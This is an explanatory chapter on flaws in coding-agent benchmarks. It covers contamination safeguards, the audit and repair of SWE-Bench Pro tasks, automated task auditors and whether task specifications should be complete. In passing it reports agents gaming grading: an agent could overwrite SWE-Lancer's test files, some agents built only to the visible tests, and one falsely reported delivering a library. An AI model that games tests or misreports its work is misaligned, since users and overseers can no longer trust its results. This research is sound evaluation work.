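The remaining safeguards are for builders who publish a benchmark but want to keep its files out of training data. One is the canary string, a marker that lets developers filter out those files. Because the string is usually long and random, it can also reveal exposure after training. A model that completes the string correctly from its first few characters must have trained on text containing it, though that text may have been a page about the benchmark rather than the tasks themselves.

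Filtering works only if the developer does it and the string is still in the text. Someone who copies a task into a blog post or a new dataset may leave the string out. The gap is larger for mined tasks, because the original pull request never had the string.

Builders can also encrypt the files they publish and put the password on the same page. A web crawler then stores unreadable data even if its owner has never heard of the benchmark, so encryption protects against accidental training better than a canary string does. But anyone can decrypt the files and post them elsewhere, and a developer can use the password to train on them deliberately.

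Both measures take almost no effort and are most useful for newly written tasks, where the benchmark files are the only source of the solution. They should also cover records of agents' runs, which contain solutions too.

The table compares how the designs handle the main routes by which a solution can reach an agent. "Open" means the design does not close that route.

| Design | Project code and pull requests | Copies of the benchmark | Published runs | Lookup during the test |
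|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mined tasks | Closed for models trained earlier | Closed for models trained earlier | Closed for models trained earlier | Open |
| Copyleft code | Closed only if developers avoid such code | Open | Open | Open |
| Held-out tasks from public code | Open | Closed while the tasks stay secret | Closed while the runs stay secret | Open |
| Tasks from private code | Closed while the code stays secret | Closed while the tasks stay secret | Closed while the runs stay secret | Closed while the code stays secret |
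| Newly written tasks | Closed until a project adopts a solution | Open after publication | Open after publication | Open once solutions are online |
| New random value for each run | Closed for the value, open for the logic | Closed for the value, open for the logic | Closed for the value, open for the logic | Closed for the value, open for the logic |
| Canary string | Open | Closed if developers filter and copies keep the string | Closed if the records carry the string | Open |
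| Encryption | Open | Closed until someone posts a readable copy | Closed if the records are encrypted too | Open for mined tasks |

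## How can faulty tasks be found and repaired?

If a task's tests reject correct work, its maintainers can add the missing detail to the specification, loosen the test or drop the task. SWE-Bench Pro added details to every specification before release to prevent this problem. About a year later, a different team still had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 public tasks.

### Adding requirements before release

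Deng and colleagues gave each SWE-Bench Pro task a specification with up to three parts. The problem statement describes the bug or feature in the style of a GitHub issue. People wrote it from commit messages, pull requests and issues, and filled in missing information. The requirements list what the solution must do, such as which routes a web service should offer. The interface names any new functions and classes that the tests call. The writers consulted the tests and the reference patch but were supposed to describe the program's behaviour, not how to implement it. Reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

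The interface fixes the fault in pylint-4551, where patches failed unless they happened to contain a function called get_annotation. The requirements can also specify values and messages, but only if the writer notices every detail that the tests check.

The people who wrote the requirements and interfaces for SWE-Bench Pro evidently missed many faults. Aggarwal and Hu had language models judge the public tasks, and the models flagged 35% of them even after reading the requirements and interfaces along with the tests. They gave 45% of the flagged tasks the worst score, 4, compared with 33% on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's repair of the benchmark. That team revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests enforced strings, types, orderings or boundary cases that the specification left open.

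The size of the tasks probably contributed, since the average reference patch in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines in four files, which gives a specification many details to cover. Someone who has just read the solution may also find it hard to notice what a newcomer would not know. The longer specifications also introduced new faults, as some contradicted the tests and others gave away the solution.

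### Auditing the tasks and the failures

Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark in several rounds to produce SWE-Bench Pro V2. They first fixed 40 containers. An automated audit then flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised these until about 700 tasks passed. Two more demanding audits followed.

In the first audit, a language model compared each specification with the tests and the reference patch, without running any code. It looked for requirements that the specification omitted or contradicted, details copied from the solution, and changed behaviour that no test checked. It also looked for missing data files and for grading lists that named a whole test file instead of particular tests. A person reviewed the results. The audit flagged 161 tasks.

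For the other audit, the team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in its developer's own scaffold and in a simple one called mini-swe-agent. A language model then reviewed the record, patch and test results from each failed run and attributed the failure to either the agent or the task. It attributed the failure to the task if the tests had rejected a patch that followed a reasonable reading of the specification. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them for the first time, which brought the total to 200.

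The small overlap suggests that reading a task is not enough to find its faults. According to Dan and colleagues, some faults stay hidden until a strong agent submits a sensible patch and fails.

Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Each worked in a programming language they use professionally. For every objection, they recorded whether it was right, partly right or wrong, and cited the line of the specification or test that showed this. High-priority objections got a second independent review and then a check by the project team.

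The engineers required the specification to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They did not edit tests to match a specification, or rewrite a correct specification to match a wrong test. They set the task aside if the tests were at fault.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised specification alone. The team accepted the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check helps catch details that a writer leaves out because they already know the answer, which was probably the problem with the original requirements. But one passing solution doesn't rule out ambiguity, since another engineer might have read the same text differently.

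The team eventually discarded 89 of the 200 flagged tasks. Fixing 73 of these would have required changes to the tests, the grading software or the container. Engineers had repaired the other 16, but the team later removed them. A final review of the whole benchmark led to edits in 340 more tasks. Most of these edits changed only the files that control grading.

### What the team repaired

The table counts each task once, under the fault that its main edit addresses.

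| Fault | Repaired and kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the specification omits | 119 | 22 |
| Specification contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Specification gives away the solution or test values | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

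The 480 tasks in the table make up 66% of the benchmark, but only 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, had unfair specifications, meaning an unstated requirement or a contradiction. That is slightly below the 23% to 25% that OpenAI's two reviews found when weak tests are left out.

Most of the other repairs concern grading. For projects written in Go, for example, the original software ran the whole repository's tests, and some runs failed because they ran out of memory or time. The 15 repairs under "Other" change wording without fixing a fault.

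The table attributes all 167 specification edits to the last audits and the final review. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier automated audit, because engineers had already revised the 387 tasks flagged by then. Dan and colleagues don't explain what happened to those revisions.

One task with a missing requirement involves Vuls, a program that scans computers for known security holes. The agent has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac, where each application is a folder whose name ends in ".app" and a file inside gives its display name. The hidden test includes an application in a folder called Sample.app whose display name can't be read, and it passes only if Vuls reports "Sample".

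The original specification required agents to preserve names exactly and trim only whitespace, so two of the agents in the failure audit reported "Sample.app" and failed the test. The new specification requires the folder's name without the ".app" extension when the agent can't read the display name. It also requires unreadable fields to be empty. No agent had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on it solved it afterwards.

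The leaked decryption fix mentioned earlier comes from a task for Tutanota, an encrypted email service. The original specification named the function and the call, aes256Decrypt, whose error handling had to change. The new version requires the application to raise its own CryptoError when the encryption library raises an error of that name. Another part of the program then converts the application's error into a KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError. The agent still learns the error names, but it has to find the code to change.

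The team could not repair some faults under its rule. In one task from the webclients collection, a function is specified to take an Element, a single part of a web page, but the test passes it a whole Document. Fixing this would have meant changing the test, so the team discarded the task.

The team also discarded a task from Flipt, which software teams use to switch features on and off. The agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests checked only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Because engineers did not write new tests, the team discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and repaired only one.

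### Do the repairs push scores up?

The table shows some of the results on the 642 remaining tasks. The last column covers the Hard split, 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Dan and colleagues ran each system without network access and graded its patches in clean containers.

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
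| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

In July 2026, the best score on the original 731 tasks was 80.3%, which is about 587 tasks. Even if that agent had failed all 89 of the discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to

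587 / 642 ≈ 91.4%.

The rest of the rise must come from the repairs or from better models.

Some repairs raise scores without making the task easier. In another Flipt task, every correct solution has to update a settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old grading software couldn't apply the tests' version on top of the agent's, so it marked the patch as wrong. Faults of this kind caused 44 runs to fail across two models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. With the corrected software, none of their runs fail this way.

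Repairs to specifications are harder to judge, because they change what the agent is told. Dan and colleagues examined 27 such repairs. Every agent had failed 18 of the tasks before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15. This improvement may mean that the tasks had been unfair, but it may also mean that the repairs gave hints that made fair, difficult tasks easier.

Using agents' failures to find faults could push scores up, because the failure audit examined only failed runs and its mistakes can only help the agents. If the audit mistakes an agent's error for a fault in the task and the engineers agree, the task is made easier or removed. Blind re-implementation doesn't catch this, because a specification that reveals too much makes a passing solution easier to write. The team could have checked by also giving a blind engineer the original specification. If that engineer's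 solution passed, the original task was probably fair.

This audit's possible effect on Opus 5's score is limited because only 39 tasks came under review solely because of it. If all 39 had been fair tasks that Opus 5 would otherwise have failed, the score would be about six points too high. The real effect is probably much smaller, since the engineers rejected many objections.

The audit also did not obviously favour the models it used. Kimi K3 took no part in it but still scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose family did. Removing tasks with too few tests can instead lower scores, because it takes away some undeserved passes.

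Scores on the Hard split need more careful interpretation, because the final review edited the specifications of 39 of its 51 tasks after the team had chosen them. Some of these tasks may have been hard only because their original specifications left something out. The split still separates systems that do about equally well on the other 591 tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the hard tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30.

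V2 does not control for memorisation, although the repairs remove one advantage of it. When the specification includes the instruction to drop the ".app" extension, having memorised that detail no longer helps. But a model may still have memorised the rest of the fix, so even if the grading is fair, a score of 99.4% may overstate how well the agent would do in unfamiliar code.

### Automated auditors

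Spending two hours of an engineer's time on each suspicious task is practical for one important benchmark, but there are too many benchmarks for this to be the usual method. Yao and colleagues cite a count of 210 new coding benchmarks in 2024 and 316 in 2025. Several teams have therefore tried to automate the audit.

Most of these tools read the task and judge whether it is fair. Aggarwal and Hu summarise two of them:

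- SPICE asks a language model to grade tasks on the scales that OpenAI's reviewers used for Verified. On 110 tasks, it agreed with the majority of reviewers 87.3% of the time about whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% of the time about the tests. It puts tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak on the same scale, so a bad grade doesn't reveal which way the score is wrong.
- Auto Benchmark Audit uses an agent to rate each task's instructions, environment and grading. Its developers applied it to 168 benchmarks, far more than people could review by hand.

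PAIChecker looks for a narrower fault, a mismatch between an issue and its linked pull request. Wang and colleagues first examined all 500 Verified tasks and found mismatches in 68 (13.6%). They then used the patterns they saw to build the tool, in which several agents check a task together. The 13.6% is lower than Aggarwal and Hu's 23% partly because a pull request can match its issue and still come with a test that is too strict.

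In 30 of the 68 tasks, the original fix was faulty. It introduced a new bug in 14 and was incomplete in 16. This matters for any tool that treats the reference patch as correct.

TestJack, the tool by Yao and colleagues, examines patches that have already passed the benchmark's tests, rather than rating tasks. An agent sets up three copies of the repository, one with the patch being examined, one with the reference patch and one with neither. It breaks the specification into separate requirements, notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover, and looks for any that the patch may violate. For each suspected violation, it writes a test that must fail on the patch and pass on the reference patch. A second agent then discards tests of behaviour that the specification doesn't require.

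TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%). The share was 7.6% on Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. Datacurve reported a much lower rate of wrongly accepted patches, 0.3%, for DeepSWE, its own benchmark. Datacurve relied on a language model's verdict, whereas TestJack rejects a patch for a single failed requirement, however minor. The two audits also used different samples, but the gap is so large that they must have used different standards for a correct patch.

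A reduced version of TestJack audits only a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. Yao and colleagues used it to find the 29 underspecified tasks in DeepSWE.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to improve a scrolling log display in Textual, a Python library for text-based programs. The display needs a flag called is_following_end, which could mean either that the user is looking at the end of the log or that the user is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. The reference patch uses the second meaning, but all 30 patches that Yao and colleagues examined use the first. They point out that one sentence defining the flag would remove the ambiguity.

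Someone reading the task alone could easily have missed this, since each meaning seems natural until the reader sees the other. However, TestJack examines only patches that pass, so it can't find tests that wrongly reject correct work. Aggarwal and Hu's judges look for that fault, which makes the two tools complementary.

### How reliable are the auditors?

An auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, and someone who relies on that reason to repair the task will change the wrong thing. An auditor that flagged every task would find all the faulty ones without identifying what was wrong with any of them.

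*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* measures how well LLMs find faulty tasks, using Task Verification Bench, a collection of faults that benchmark builders have acknowledged by releasing corrected tasks. The LLM sees only the original task and has to name the fault that the builders later fixed. Many studies count every flag as a success, even if it names the wrong fault, and doing so here overstated the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4, working as an agent, correctly identified between 35% and 60% of the faults in tasks from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

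The same paper reports that when GPT-5.4 could run code, it tended to attempt the task, fail and attribute the failure to its own solution, even when the benchmark was at fault. Gemini mostly avoided this error. The paper concludes that such auditors can reduce the work of human reviewers when the fault is in the text, but that an expert is still needed for faults in the environment.

Aggarwal and Hu's 89% figure for known faulty tasks also counts every task that was flagged, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. It is probably less inflated than most such figures, because their judges look for only one kind of fault and have to name the test lines responsible. When a model loosened those lines, 61% of the failed patches passed, so many of the diagnoses must have been close to right.

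The faults an audit finds also depend on which model performs it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models audit the same 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark for biological data analysis. Each model reported between 43 and 114 faults. Four of the models reported between 31 and 34 incomplete instructions, and the fifth reported 78. The models differed even more on whether the grading covered enough cases, reporting between 0 and 23 faults of this kind.

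Many false alarms come from disagreements about what the task's author intended. In *Veritas*, a second model tries to refute every reported fault. It rejected 565 reports, judging in 83% of cases that the behaviour was intended or the problem was exaggerated. Only 4% of the rejected reports were based on misread code or invented numbers. Engineers working on SWE-Bench Pro V2 likewise rejected objections about leaked solutions more often than any other kind.

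Running code can settle some disputes about whether a task is faulty. *Veritas* counts a task as faulty only after a demonstration, such as showing that a deliberately damaged solution gets full marks. It confirmed faults this way in 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and 57 of 146 from τ²-bench, two agent benchmarks. Demonstrations work best for exposing weak tests, because they can't settle what a specification requires.

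### A checklist for builders

Benchmark builders can prevent many of these faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* turns its two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into practical checks in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. A third part of the checklist covers how builders report results. The table gives the rules that matter most for coding tasks, with examples of what went wrong without them.

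| Rule | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent away from the answers and tests | In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. |
| Freeze the environment at release | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points. |
| Prove that each task can be solved, and investigate odd results in trial runs | In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, agents always passed one type of attack because of a shortcut in the network. |
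| Have people check the tests, and measure how much of the code they cover | Tests in SWE-bench Verified accept some wrong patches. |
| Vary the test inputs, including their size and format | KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points. |
| Make sure that doing nothing can't succeed | In part of τ-bench, an agent that returned empty answers scored 38%. |

Under the checklist's reporting guidelines, builders should publish the tasks and grading software, take steps against contamination, give the statistical uncertainty of scores, and compare those scores with simple baselines. If they can't remove a fault, they should estimate how much it affects the results.

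The researchers applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, and none met all the reporting rules. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench. In one of its tasks, the agent must attack a database by sending it the command SLEEP, which makes it pause. The grader only checked whether the word appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass without causing a pause. This flaw had raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points.

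None of the checklist's rules for code explicitly covers tests that require something the specification omits. Checking the tests "for correctness and quality" could include looking for this problem, but a reviewer might check only that the tests pass on the reference patch and cover enough code. The pylint-4551 tests would meet both criteria. Adding the rule that Dan and colleagues gave their engineers, and having someone attempt the task without seeing the solution, would fill this gap.

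Benchmark builders have begun to assess their own work against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that improve scientific models, goes through all three parts and names the lack of a human baseline as its main shortcoming. Trial runs had revealed shortcuts, which the team closed. A self-assessment makes omissions easier to see, but outsiders still have to check whether it is accurate.

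### Repair or replace?

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that a benchmark becomes easiest to correct once the best agents approach a perfect score, which is when developers usually move to a harder one. Strong agents expose faults by finding shortcuts or producing correct answers that the grader rejects, while weak agents fail before they reach many of the faults.

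Nadgir and colleagues use the example of CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data of a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini reported a nearly perfect score after correcting some grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then examined the records of the best agents with a tool that uses language models to flag suspicious actions. They looked for failed tasks in which the grader had rejected correct work, and for passed tasks in which the agent had not actually reproduced the paper. In both groups, they checked whether a file already contained the answer.

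They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Unlike the failure audit of SWE-Bench Pro, this method can lower scores as well as raise them. But after the repairs, the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version and the next four missed only one each, so the high scores had not depended on the shortcuts.

Nadgir and colleagues also show that a benchmark can still measure differences in cost and between scaffolds after the top scores have converged. Two of the agents that missed one task differed in cost by about 60%. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another, a difference that a leaderboard listing only the best result would hide. Such comparisons make sense only if the tasks are fair, because otherwise an agent's time and cost may include work on tasks that can't be solved.

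Terminal-Bench's maintainers also chose repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how agents gathered evidence, including user complaints, about suspected faults in version 2.0 and proposed corrections. The maintainers reviewed the corrections and released version 2.1 with the ones they accepted. The audit included checks for drift, where a task stops working because something it depends on has changed. Reading the tasks had not reliably revealed drift. In some of the revised tasks, the reference solution or the agents had hit memory or disk space limits.

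Repairing a benchmark makes it harder to follow scores over time, because a score on version 2.0 can't be compared directly with one on version 2.1. Yao and colleagues record the exact version of every benchmark they audit for this reason. Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number each version and publish the grade of every run, so that others can see which tasks caused a change in scores.

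Repair also can't reverse contamination, so a public benchmark becomes less useful over time for measuring what an agent can do in unfamiliar code. Dan and colleagues suggest that a company can still use it to test changes to its agent, by running the changed agent on tasks that all recent systems solve and investigating any failures.

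## Should a benchmark task state everything the solver needs?

When a task's tests demand something its specification omits, builders can add the missing detail, as SWE-Bench Pro's builders did before release. Some benchmark builders object that people who use coding agents rarely spell out everything they want, so a benchmark that does spell everything out may measure how well an agent follows instructions rather than whether it can work out what someone needs.

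### The case for full specifications

A grade should depend on the quality of the agent's work, not on luck in guessing the original developer's choices. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls a task unsolvable if it tests for behaviour that appears in neither the instructions nor the codebase.

Correct solutions can also differ from the reference patch. In their review of patch validation, Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed from the developer's version. Some of these changed a different part of the program.

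In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and made a version of each that leaves out the rules on what the agent may access or change, though the grader still enforces them. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of 2,880 runs on these versions, but no run passed, because every run that finished had broken a rule. Some of these failures may be deserved, since a careful agent should avoid secret files even if nobody mentions them, but when every agent scores zero, the score can't be used to tell which agents are careful.

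### The case for short requests

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that real requests often allow several good designs, and that public benchmarks either reject some of these designs or use "unnaturally explicit prompts" that leave the agent no need to interpret what the user meant. Jain makes the same argument in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. For example, telling the agent to return "0-0-0" in the SelectDateWidget task makes the tests fair, but the agent no longer has to decide what the widget should do with an impossible date.

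Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, uses requests that Cursor engineers made while working with the company's agent. The median description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task that consists of a stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong module, and the agent has to notice the mistake.

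A short request can still be fully specified. In one CursorBench task, a developer complains that a scoring job reports failure at the end even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and points to the code and the server logs. The cause is hard to find because a build tool has translated the code in a way that makes an old error persist between attempts. But the desired behaviour is clear, so a hidden test could check it fairly.

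Cursor sells a coding agent and trains its own models on similar sessions, so it benefits if customers trust this benchmark. Cursor reports that its model Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.1 points on CursorBench but trailed it by 2.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in the same scaffold. Composer may suit Cursor's users better, or the benchmark may favour a model trained for it. Jain says that CursorBench rankings match the company's measurements of user experience more closely than public benchmarks do, but gives no error rate for the AI graders. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard.

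The best score on Cursor's current leaderboard is 65.4%, while several agents exceed 95% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The short task descriptions may explain only part of this difference, because CursorBench solutions are also long, with a median of 181 changed lines in the version the report describes.

Rewriting existing tasks gives a more direct comparison. In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) of Microsoft studied usage data from a chat-based coding assistant, then rewrote formal issues from SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript part of Multi-SWE-bench and a private C# benchmark as the kind of request a user would type. They conclude that scores on the original issues overstate some models' capabilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on the private one.

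Lost information is a likelier cause of the lower scores on Verified than the new wording alone. When Chen and colleagues reworded the benchmark's issues without removing requirements, two of three models scored exactly as before. If a rewritten request omits a detail that the original tests still check, the lower score partly measures unfair grading. The larger effect on public benchmarks could also mean that the original issues help models remember the fixes, but the benchmarks differ in language and difficulty too.

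Short requests between colleagues also rely on shared knowledge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) considers the possibility that an issue depends on emails or chat messages an agent can't see, although METR was confident that agents could solve the tasks it used. A benchmark that copies a short message without the surrounding conversation may be less realistic than it looks.

### How a deliberate gap can be fair

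A benchmark can satisfy both the fairness argument, which is mainly about the grader, and the realism argument, which is about the request. A gap in the task statement is a fault if the builders left it by accident and the grade depends on one hidden answer. Builders can leave a gap on purpose and still grade fairly if they accept every reasonable way of filling it or let the agent ask about it.

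For SelectDateWidget, a fair grader could accept either "0-0-0" or the values the visitor submitted, as long as the page doesn't crash. This would test whether the agent can make a sensible choice by itself. Alternatively, the agent could ask what the widget should return, and the tests could require that answer. This would test whether the agent notices that it needs to ask.

Lu and colleagues use the first approach in FrontierCode. Their task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, but the agent also receives the project's rules for testing and style. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to each solution, so that a different function name or error message doesn't cause a failure. Each task's author also writes a valid solution that differs from the original, to check that the grading criteria aren't too rigid to accept it.

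Builders can't rely only on writing complete specifications, because they don't notice every gap. Yao and colleagues found such gaps in DeepSWE and in every benchmark they checked with the reduced version of TestJack.

### Letting the agent ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. Agents worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who could answer questions. The simulated user was another model that was given the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing.

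Asking questions improved every model's performance, by up to 74% relative to working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full issue, but Llama 3.1 70B recovered only 54%. These models are now old, and they rarely asked questions unless the instructions required it, so the experiment made asking compulsory.

The shortened issues keep code snippets and error messages less often than naturally vague ones do. The simulated user answers only from the original issue, so it can't repair a task that was already faulty. An agent that asked what SelectDateWidget should return would learn nothing. Qwen 3 Coder supplied some missing details from its own knowledge, which the researchers say may have inflated its score.

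Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove information more selectively. They start with tasks that agents can solve, so that later failures are more likely to come from the gap. A language model divides the instructions into pieces that describe the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranks the pieces by

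priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The researchers delete one or two pieces of information from a task and run agents on the resulting variant. They call a gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if the results vary and "benign" if the agent reliably fills it in. Of their 285 variants, 100 were made from 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Of those 100, 31 are outcome-critical, 34 divergent and 35 benign.

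The table shows how many Pro tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. The first column of scores covers the 75 original tasks, and the next two cover the 100 variants.

| Model | Full instructions | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
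| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often, and the only one that gained much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 variants without asking. Only 69 were divergent or benign, so it must have solved at least 10 of the 31 "outcome-critical" variants, which were supposed to be impossible without the missing information. It may have inferred the details from the code, or remembered them, because the tasks are public. The "outcome-critical" label therefore describes what happened in the trial runs and doesn't prove that the information was unavailable.

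Questions also interrupt the user. On variants of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either waiting to help or very busy. In 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The busy user's answers still produced an improvement of 16.7 points, about two thirds of the 25.6 points gained with the waiting user. A benchmark that rewards only the final result would favour the agent that asks more.

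AM-Bench covers more kinds of gap. It has 48 complete tasks and six reduced variants of each, for 288 variants in total, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds three times on every version, complete or reduced, for 20,160 runs. A run passes if it completes the task and obeys the original constraints.

| Instructions | Completed | Passed |
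|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask failed the task. To estimate how agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. With this adjustment, the pass rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with missing goals, but reaches only 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints. Agents seldom ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect exists, so letting them ask questions doesn't make every omission fair.

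The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second with complete instructions but fourth and fifth on average across the reduced variants. This supports Cursor's view that full specifications can hide differences between models. However, AM-Bench accepts only solutions that match the original intention, so the ranking may have changed partly because some models guess that intention more often.

Other benchmarks grade clarification separately from code or apply it to larger projects. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) scores how well an agent recovers unstated requirements and also tests its patch. Separate results can show whether an agent misunderstood the request or failed to write the code. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has agents build whole projects, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture and not just one function.

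### Stated requirements that nobody tests

Even a complete specification doesn't ensure that agents do everything it asks. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table in another programming framework. They gave the agents a working version to copy, so it was clear how the table should behave. The instructions also explicitly required a reusable library of components that other programs could use.

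The Microsoft researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 nine times each and graded the results with 222 hidden tests. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones passed, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests.

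In seven of those eleven, however, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was either missing or unused. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, then reported that it had delivered one. To confirm that the unused parts did nothing, Ma and colleagues disabled them. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. When they did the same to a run that used its library, 12 of the 29 failed.

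The experiment covered one task with few runs. Coding benchmarks usually don't let agents run the hidden tests, and all six agents without that access built real libraries. The result is more relevant to companies that let an agent work until a set of tests passes. These companies need to check every part of the request that matters to them, including how the code is organised.

### Grading open tasks

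Tests can't easily judge whether a library is reusable or an explanation is complete, so some benchmarks use written criteria or human experts.

| Method | Main errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Reject valid alternatives or miss untested behaviour | Skilled work to write, little to run |
| Tests adapted to each solution | May adapt away a real mistake | An AI model has to examine each solution |
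| Written rubric with an AI judge | May demand one approach, and the judge can misread the work | Experts write and review many criteria for each task |
| Comparison by human experts | Experts disagree and may favour a style | Over an hour per comparison in GDPval |

SWE Atlas, by Raghavendra and colleagues, has 284 tasks that ask agents to answer questions about code, write tests or reorganise code. Many of the requests are deliberately incomplete. A judge grades each solution against a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. A task has between 10 and 17 criteria on average, and a solution has to meet all the essential ones.

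Rubrics catch faults that tests miss. On the refactoring tasks, every model would score between 60% and 80% if only the tests counted, but the best score is 48.6% when the rubrics count too. Agents often leave old code behind or miss places that need the same change.

The AI judge in SWE Atlas is fairly consistent. On 200 gradings, its agreement with humans had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When it graded 510 criteria five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. Small errors still add up when a solution has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria at random, a solution that met all ten of its criteria would fail about 18% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

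A judge can be consistent and still apply an unfair criterion. Three experts therefore reviewed every SWE Atlas task, and the team removed criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Some of the remaining criteria may still require more than the request implies. One question, as the paper summarises it, is why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced and explained the fault, but failed because it hadn't also shown what happens when a reply matches no user. Unless the full question includes that case, the rubric contains a hidden requirement.

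FrontierCode has a similar example. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but the solution fails because a later change to LOG_WARNING could send the first line to a different place from the rest. A maintainer might well insist on this in a review, and a contributor could correct it in a minute, but the agent gets no chance to revise its solution.

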